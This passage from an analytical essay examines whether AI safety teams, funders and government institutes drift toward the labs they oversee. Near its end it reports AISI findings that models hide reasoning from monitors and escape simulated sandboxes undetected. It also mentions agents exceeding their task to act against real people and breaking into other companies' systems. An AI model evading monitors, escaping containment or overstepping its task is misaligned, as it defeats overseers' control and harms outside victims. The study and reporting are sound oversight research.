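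This is the clearest case of drift at either company, because OpenAI had specified how much computing power it would give the team, people close to the team reported a shortfall, and the team's leader blamed it on competition with products for resources. Some doubt remains because OpenAI had not said how it would spread the computing power over four years, so it could have planned to give most of it later. Sutskever had also voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The conflict that followed may explain his departure better than a shortage of chips, but it does not explain why OpenAI turned down the team's requests.

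OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AI that can do most human work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. OpenAI closed the team, moving its economists under the new chief economist and its other members to various teams. The test is hard to apply here because Brundage chose to leave and OpenAI had not publicly promised the team any particular resources or powers.

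OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. The team had six or seven members and was not a technical safety team. OpenAI closed it in February 2026, moved its members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". A spokesperson described this as routine reorganization in a fast-moving company.

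OpenAI closed three safety teams in 21 months, but a company that reorganizes constantly will also close many teams unrelated to safety. The closures would be stronger evidence of a pattern if OpenAI's safety teams lasted less time than other teams of the same size, and nobody outside the company has the figures to check. OpenAI also kept other safety staff, including a Preparedness team that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

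Moving safety researchers into product groups can be an improvement, because they work closer to the models people use. But they also lose a leader who can argue for their budget, and problems that don't affect the next release become easier to postpone. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on one such problem, how to control future AI systems. The share of computing power that OpenAI now uses for this research would show whether the work survived, but the company does not publish it.

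### The race to the top

Anthropic's main defence of competing at all is what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists. Rivals and lawmakers can dismiss academics or protesters who demand an expensive safeguard, because those critics don't have to run a business with it, but they cannot easily dismiss a competitor that uses the safeguard and still wins customers. Employees and customers of other companies then start to ask for it, and legislators feel safe requiring it. Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions supports this last step, as he found that officials care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry.

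The argument also explains why Anthropic insists on staying at the frontier, since few would copy a company that was losing. In 2026 the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later admitted that the company could have handled this comment better.

There is evidence for several of these steps. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like the RSP since 2023, by Williams and Freund's count, and California, New York and the European Union have written similar requirements into their rules. However, safety frameworks were easy to copy, and Anthropic was not the only influence. METR was promoting the idea, the British government asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Without Anthropic's example, many companies would probably still have adopted frameworks, though these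 might have come later or been vaguer.

A better example is the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed theirs largely because the RSP required models at level 3 to withstand attempts to get around their restrictions. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the filters into every product, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and partners had to run the same filters on their own platforms. He doubts that Anthropic would have got as far without something very much like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

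Anthropic turned on these protections in May 2025, and some other companies have since introduced similar filters. OpenAI strengthened its own biological safeguards in July 2025, when it released an agent it chose to treat as a high biological risk. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, or both companies' models may have been reaching the same level of danger at about the same time. It would help to know whether OpenAI's engineers began work before or after Anthropic showed that such filters were commercially tolerable.

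Weaker commitments seem to spread as well. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote about rivals without safeguards, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Again, OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic, since both companies faced the same competitors. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting its reports and roadmaps. DiMaggio and Powell's theory gives them reason to worry, because a lab under commercial pressure can copy the part of a respected rival's policy that saves money.

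The race to the top also has drawbacks that a count of copied safeguards leaves out. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, published a list of things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated the recent calls for a slowdown.

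Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety. It had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, supported export controls and run strict biological filters. He also counted its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. The list is decent evidence against the view that Anthropic cares only about revenue, but weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires rivals to follow. None of the examples of copying clearly involves a safeguard that slowed a rival's progress by much.

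### Lobbying for limits

Williams and Freund pointed out in early 2026 that if the real obstacle to pausing is that competitors would carry on, Anthropic should want laws that bind them all. They judged that the company was doing less to bring about such laws than its own reasoning called for.

Anthropic's earlier record on regulation was mixed. In 2024 it refused to support SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, unless legislators weakened it. Among other changes, it wanted the state to act only after a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, rather than enforce safety standards in advance. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mainly requires transparency. Amodei maintains that the company argued for a stronger version than passed.

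In June 2026 the company went further and proposed a government testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wanted labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

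The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in October, points the other way. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law, with wording that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. The federal rules replacing those laws would have set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the federal proposal it was based on. Because it removed so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

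The bill looks like accommodation. Much of the industry wants a single federal law that replaces state laws, and Anthropic may have offered it to win support for the safety provisions. If so, the offer is not drift as long as the company still wants the stronger rules.

Amodei's November proposals are closer to continued dissent, because they would restrict Anthropic's own training and go well beyond what Congress had been willing to pass. But Anthropic gives up little by dissenting until a law passes. The company offered in its S-1 to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

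The gap between the bill and the essay may matter more than either document. Anthropic, under pressure, might be demanding strict limits in public while negotiating for looser ones in private, or it might have changed its position after Calvin and others criticized the bill. These explanations lead to different predictions about 2027. If Anthropic changed its position, its lobbyists should now be asking Congress for the power to block training, even at the risk of losing the federal override of state laws.

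## Careers and friendships across labs, funders and watchdogs

Many of the people who write safety policies at the labs have worked or trained with the people who fund safety research and check the labs' claims. These ties can lead people to accommodate the labs without any order from a boss or a donor. Labs tend to attract and hire people who already think it reasonable to work there. New staff then work alongside colleagues who have models to release, and can come to accept a risk that once seemed intolerable. Company shares also give them a stake in the lab's success. People at evaluators, funders and institutes may want a lab job later, which gives them a reason not to offend the labs.

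Departures can have the same effect as hiring. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 40 of them strongly critical of its plans, and hires no replacements. If a quarter of the critics leave each year but only a twentieth of the others, about 17 critics and 51 others remain after three years, so the critics' share falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind.

### How the community recruits

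Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. According to the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, they started with grants made by the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt. They also interviewed members of the community and looked at the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career service linked to effective altruism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It calls the group an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

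A typical recruit joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. Fellowships and boot camps then introduce recruits to people in the field, and some go on to jobs at the labs. The 80,000 Hours job board presented roles at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce the risk from AI, so a recruit could take one without feeling they had changed sides.

Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she adds that some computer science professors took FTX money to free themselves from teaching and did not look into the ideas behind it. People who stay for their friends may find it harder to quarrel in public than to change their minds.

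Reputation among colleagues matters more if researchers rarely check each other's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

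Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the AI safety community keeps its influence because its members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organizations. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points to donors who pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms. She also estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety.

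These examples show access, but showing influence would require finding decisions that would have gone differently without that access. The study also leaves out rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers, so it cannot show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. Ahmed is an open critic who regards much of the fear of AI as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2024 than after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, but her account of recruitment doesn't depend on it.

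### Seeking power for a good cause

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he made his argument, sees a similar pattern from inside the community. He calls AI safety "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who worry about AI risk when it awards jobs and grants. He thinks members seek power because they judge actions by their results, feel that time is short and focus on elites, and he does not accuse them of selfishness.

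Outsiders cannot easily tell sincere concern from ordinary ambition, because a sincere person and a careerist would both take the influential job. Ngo argues that society therefore resists groups that gather power, whatever reasons they give. His examples are attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expects people who are much better at winning power struggles to get involved as AI becomes more important. He recommends that the AI safety community inform the public, support safeguards against concentrated power and value competent decision-makers even if they don't yet worry about AI. One reader replied that the community could instead get better at winning power struggles.

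Ngo admits that no group achieves anything without some power. His claim that the AI safety movement seeks more of it than most advocacy groups is plausible, but he offers no measurements. His argument is more useful for explaining how drift could go unnoticed. Sincere people and ambitious people make different choices only when using their access would mean losing it, for example when an adviser must decide whether to publish something damaging about a lab.

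### From the funder to the lab

A good measure of movement between labs, funders and evaluators would have to include people who stayed in their jobs and compare the moves with normal turnover in a small profession. Individual cases can only show which routes people take.

Holden Karnofsky's career path is the best known. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* says he helped run the grantmaker until July 2023. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he writes that he left because he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. At Carnegie, a think tank, he planned to study early signs of dangerous AI capabilities and the protective measures they call for. He later covered the same subjects in his work on Anthropic's safety policy.

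Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind its AI grants, lost at least three researchers in 2025. Tom Davidson went to the research institute Forethought, and Joe Carlsmith, who had led the team, went to Anthropic. Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research a few months before Redwood received a large grant from the same funder. Redwood had its own reasons to need money that year, and moves like these would happen in a small field even if nobody sought an advantage. But they mean that grantmakers must often judge the work of former colleagues.

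People also join AI labs from government. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Matt Clifford would step down as chair of a British state research agency after criticism of his new full-time role at Anthropic.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains such a move more fully than most. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and was leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, partly because his philosophy background suited the job, and he wanted to see up close the developments he had written about from a distance. He acknowledged that the work might matter less than he hoped, since most of the danger may come from AI systems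 that disobey such a document.

Carlsmith then goes through the objections to working at a lab, and grants a good deal of each:

- **Anthropic may do more harm than good.** He thinks it is good on balance, because it can share evidence of danger and set an example to other labs. He is less sure of this than he would like, and distrusts arguments that rely on the company making very costly sacrifices.
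- **Slowing AI down may be easier from outside.** He agrees that some form of restraint is extremely important, but he thinks the world also needs technical safety work, and that labs can support restraint.
- **Anthropic already employs too many safety researchers.** He accepts that this could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticize the company. He knowingly adds to the problem.
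- **The job may limit what he says.** Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He may publish other writing freely as long as he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed.
- **The job may change what he believes.** He plans to keep talking to people with different views, but he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions.
- **Outsiders may take his move as an endorsement.** He states that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

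Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on equity. One asked why someone who would help to judge Claude should stand to lose a fortune if the conclusion were to stop. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now, both to donate and for the sake of his own freedom and his family, and might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee wrote that equity hardly affected their judgement compared with friends, a secure high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. A reader pointed out that people are poor judges of their own biases. But if the employee is right, paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would remove only a small part of the pressure.

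Carlsmith's case counts somewhat against the idea that labs hire only uncritical people, since he had published his fears about AI for years. But most of that writing was about the dangers of AI in general, so someone who had spent those years documenting Anthropic's broken promises would be a better test. Outsiders can also compare his post with what he writes later. If he becomes less worried about AI without citing new evidence, his surroundings would be a likely explanation.

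### Leaving, speaking up or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives their complaints time to have an effect. But managers listen partly because they fear losing people, so an employee who would never leave has little influence. Those who care most may also leave first, and the organization then loses its best critics.

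Hirschman thought it was especially hard to leave an organization that harms everyone. A customer who returns a bad car is rid of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. The worse officials expect things to get, the more they feel they must stay to prevent the worst. A researcher who fears human extinction faces an extreme version of this problem, because leaving a lab offers no protection from what it builds.

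He also described how governments tame officials who have doubts. During the Vietnam War, doubting became an accepted role for some of President Johnson's advisers. Colleagues listened politely, which eased everyone's conscience, but the policy stayed the same. Safety staff could end up in this role while sincerely believing they are restraining the company. To tell whether they are, one would need to know which releases or training runs their objections had changed.

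AI researchers have had unusually good bargaining power, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributed to a small pool of talent and a strong shared culture. Their threat to leave may be getting weaker, however, because a company whose models do a growing share of its research will depend less on each researcher.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, called on other staff to rethink their work, and announced that he was quitting the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

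He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that equity makes his fear more credible, as does his equally harsh criticism of OpenAI, in which he still owned shares. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence of alarm inside the labs but weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

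Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He named nobody, and Anthropic's S-1 soon gave investors a similar warning. If he is right, though, public statements from the labs understate how worried their staff are.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and Responsible Scaling Policy, and called for a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. City AM noted that two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers partly sided with Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought the risk from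 current models was low. Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies carry on.

Employees of most companies could hardly give such warnings in public and keep their jobs. Anthropic deserves credit for tolerating them, but the warnings also fit its message that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it. An employee who publicly opposed a particular release or lobbying position would better test Anthropic's tolerance.

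### Letters and donations

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, looks like a much larger revolt. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop tools to slow down automated AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August.

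The employees who signed the open letter were not defying their employers. Dario Amodei signed on the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) mentions other senior executives. OpenAI issued a statement supporting the letter's aim, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman had also begun to speak of pacing development after the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The letter shows how widely people in the labs accepted the idea of a coordinated slowdown, but it is little evidence of whether they would oppose their own company.

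Other petitions asked for more. According to a comment on Carlsmith's post, some lab employees signed an earlier statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Carlsmith had not signed, mainly because he was unsure about requiring public support. Earlier in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement with the Pentagon that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories as fearing that the government was trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". These employees risked more than the July signatories because they opposed business that their own employers might want.

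Some OpenAI staff also used political donations to oppose their leadership. The company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Alex Bores to lose his congressional primary in June 2026. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. American campaign records list donors' employers, so these employees could not expect to stay anonymous. The largest donors may not be typical of the staff, but their gifts show that people can work at a lab and own its shares without adopting its leaders' politics.

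Anthropic's staff and leaders donated to the same side. This could be because the company hires people who agree with it, because employees follow their leaders, or because both groups want regulation. Comparing recent hires' donations before and after they joined would help separate these explanations.

### Contracts that bought silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

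Because of these agreements, the earlier silence of former OpenAI staff is almost no evidence that they were content. Carlsmith also lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic. In July 2024 Anthropic said that people who had signed them could say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they complained of broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal.

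California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. European Union whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

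California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Coxon probably would not have qualified, because he worked on pretraining, took his warning to the public, and feared an industry-wide race more than any specific danger. The law also does not protect evaluators or grantees who keep quiet because they hope to work at a lab, since they are not yet its employees.

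## Working inside and for governments

Some people who feared advanced AI went to work for governments instead of labs. Civil servants have no product to release and no shares that might fall when they publish bad news. But governments also want the economic growth and military strength that AI promises, and they need the labs' cooperation to find out what the latest models can do.

### How local partners changed the Tennessee Valley Authority

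The sociologist Philip Selznick examined a similar dependence in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), which *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) counts as one of his two most-cited works. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The new agency had powerful opponents and promised to work through existing local institutions. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or survival.

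In *formal* co-optation, an organization gives people public seats and duties but keeps the decisions to itself. The TVA did this with county farmers' associations, which helped run its fertilizer trials but had little say over the programme. In *informal* co-optation, an organization quietly shares real power with someone strong enough to damage it. The TVA did this by handing its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which were allied with the Farm Bureau, the lobby of the better-off farmers.

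The TVA's agricultural staff then came to represent the colleges' views inside the agency. The staff opposed the TVA's policy of keeping wide strips of land around the reservoirs in public ownership, and the agency eventually gave the policy up. They also resisted working with another federal agency that lent money to poor farmers. The TVA gained local support and survived, but its farm policy now suited its partners better than it suited the reformers who had welcomed its creation.

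People who accuse AI safety groups of being co-opted usually mean something like Selznick's formal co-optation. But the risk in informal co-optation is that a government institute that cannot work without the labs might adopt their views, as the TVA adopted those of the colleges.

*Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis, disputes Selznick's account of the TVA and explains the agency's early development through open conflict and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the TVA may have lost some of its aims in fights rather than bargained them away.

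### When joining the state pays

In *Green States and Social Movements* (2003), the political theorist John Dryzek and his colleagues compared environmentalists in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway to find out when a movement gains by entering the state. They argued that every state must keep order, defend itself, sustain the economic growth that pays for both, and keep the public's consent. A movement gains real influence inside the state if it can connect its aim to one of these needs. Otherwise it gets committee seats and small concessions, and the public loses an independent critic.

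Norway brought environmental groups into official committees early and helped to fund them. The groups won moderate policies, but little pressure remained outside the state. West Germany kept its environmentalists out for years, and they built a strong movement that later had more far-reaching effects. The comparison covers four countries, which differ in too many ways to prove the theory, but it does show that exclusion can leave a movement stronger.

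The theory implies fairly clearly that governments will pay willingly for protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, because it fits a state's need to defend itself. A pause in AI development conflicts with growth, and with defence too if rival countries carry on, so the theory implies that governments will resist one until officials come to see uncontrolled AI as a security threat in its own right.

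Working with the state on its terms has drawbacks. A reader of policy writer Anton Leicht's essay on AI safety strategy cited the American scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. To influence policy, they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent instead of questioning it. Their expertise then became a weakness, because equally qualified scientists contradicted them and the public stopped regarding either side as objective.

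### Does government money silence nonprofits?

The same worry applies more directly to nonprofits that take public money. In the 1960s, some of Chicago's large Black churches stayed fairly quiet during the civil rights movement because they depended on Mayor Richard Daley's patronage. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, cite this case and examine whether it was typical.

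Public money could reduce nonprofits' political activity in several ways. Leaders may fear punishment, lose time for advocacy to grant paperwork, or misunderstand the law. In a survey from 2000, 68% of executives wrongly believed that an organization with some government funding could not lobby at all. But public money could also increase political activity. A nonprofit with a government contract has a reason to lobby for a larger one, and officials who need its services will hesitate to punish it. A study of New York State found that public agencies and nonprofits reported almost equal dependence on each other.

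Chaves and his co-authors could not measure these mechanisms separately, so they measured the net effect of government funding on political activity. One sample covered 1,236 religious congregations across the United States. The other followed nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul over time, so the researchers could check whether funding predicted later changes in political activity. They also controlled for how involved each organization was in its community, because more involved organizations might both seek grants and engage in politics. In both samples, government funding either increased political activity or had no effect on it.

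The result is good evidence against a general silencing effect, though only about 3% of American congregations received government money, so there were few funded ones to compare. It is weaker evidence about the content of what nonprofits say. A shelter that lobbies for higher payments and stops criticizing the mayor could count as more active than before. The study also left out groups whose main purpose is political, which have the most criticism to give up. Political scientists still argue over whether the result holds for those groups.

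The point about mutual dependence is probably the most useful for AI safety. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so a government that wants such tests cannot easily replace a critical tester with a quieter one.

### Britain's institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million. Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates for both the institute and the international summit where he presented it.

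The institute also recruited from the labs. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming a research director at the institute and later its chief scientist. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought coordination was important and that too few people were working on it. By the end of 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

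The institute is not a regulator, and no British law requires companies to submit models to it before release. It has to persuade labs to give it access, which puts the labs in much the same position as the agricultural colleges. The government also limits the purpose of the institute's publications. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The announcement praised companies for "huge strides" on safeguards. Testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later model. The announcement also acknowledged that testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way.

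On February 14, 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked talk of AI safety at a summit in Paris, so Britain had a diplomatic motive for the change.

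Leicht argued that same month that a new name is useless without a new agenda, because officials will soon notice that the head of AI security looks just like the former head of AI safety. He was mainly thinking of Washington. In Britain, the new name seems to have protected much of the old agenda. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI systems, and Irving was still working on alignment when he left. It dropped its work on bias, which many people in AI safety had treated as a side issue. From the movement's point of view, the change looks more like accommodation than mission drift, though a researcher who cared about bias would disagree.

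Kyle was blunter with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In a July 2025 letter, he told it to focus on defence and security and suggested that it replace its leaders. He added that further investment would depend on the results, as the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* recounts. The head's resignation is not clear evidence of government pressure, because 93 of the institute's staff had already declared that they had no confidence in its leadership. But the letter shows that British ministers were willing to use funding to redirect a research institute.

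That autumn Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as confirming the focus on national security. The UK government's *Interim Director* page now describes the institute's purpose as understanding and reducing the "security risks" of AI. An intelligence officer may be less inclined than an academic to publish, but he is unlikely to want a job at an AI lab and so has less reason to fear the labs.

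### A test of whether the institute has gone soft

The institute relies on AI labs for access, but this does not seem to have made it vague about them. In December 2026 it published results that should have embarrassed two of the largest labs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examined whether people could still catch AI agents misbehaving in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

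One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular thoughts out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

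In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (36% × 45%). The researchers also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

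The institute named the companies behind both models but withheld the developer of a third, codenamed DERWENT. That model, which escaped in 32% of its attempts, was not the worst performer, and the institute may have withheld the name as a condition of testing an unreleased model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also states flatly that "alignment is not solved", a claim that does not help labs market their models.

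These publications are strong evidence against the charge that the institute hides bad news, but weaker evidence against a subtler kind of softening. The institute depends on being useful, and because its work is oversight, it benefits from finding that AI needs more of it. Advising a particular company to delay a particular release would do it more harm. The drafts would help settle the matter if they showed what changes companies had requested before publication.

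In August 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then restricted the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. The institute might not have been able to keep the incident secret for long, because there were outside victims, but it published a fairly detailed account of what had gone wrong.

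### Irving's departure

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he is leaving his post as chief scientist to move back to California for family reasons. He will start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise the institute. He calls the job his favourite so far and asks experienced researchers to apply for it. Outsiders may suspect a protest because the institute has changed its name and hired a spy agency's AI chief, but nothing in his account supports this.

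People who stay on as advisers have reason to be polite, so his praise is weaker evidence than his specific observations. He thinks friction with the rest of government has in many ways lessened, because officials gave the institute more freedom once it produced results. He also describes some influence on policy. In his first few days, for example, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. When the institute began researching how to contain AI systems that may disobey, no developer had defences of this kind in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose, although they might have done so anyway.

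Irving is more critical of the labs. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most important safety research had to happen inside a company, where researchers have the best access to models. He now calls this "a bad take". In his view, safety teams at the labs pursue a rather narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and independent groups could try others. One would expect the opposite view from someone the labs had co-opted, and he is acting on his by founding a nonprofit.

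Other leadership changes at the institute look more like promotions than protests. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to run AI policy in the department that houses it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 but kept her old job, so the institute was no longer her sole focus, as Transformer noted. An adviser to the prime minister can influence decisions that an institute without legal powers cannot, so the movement probably gained more from her appointment than the institute lost.

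### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

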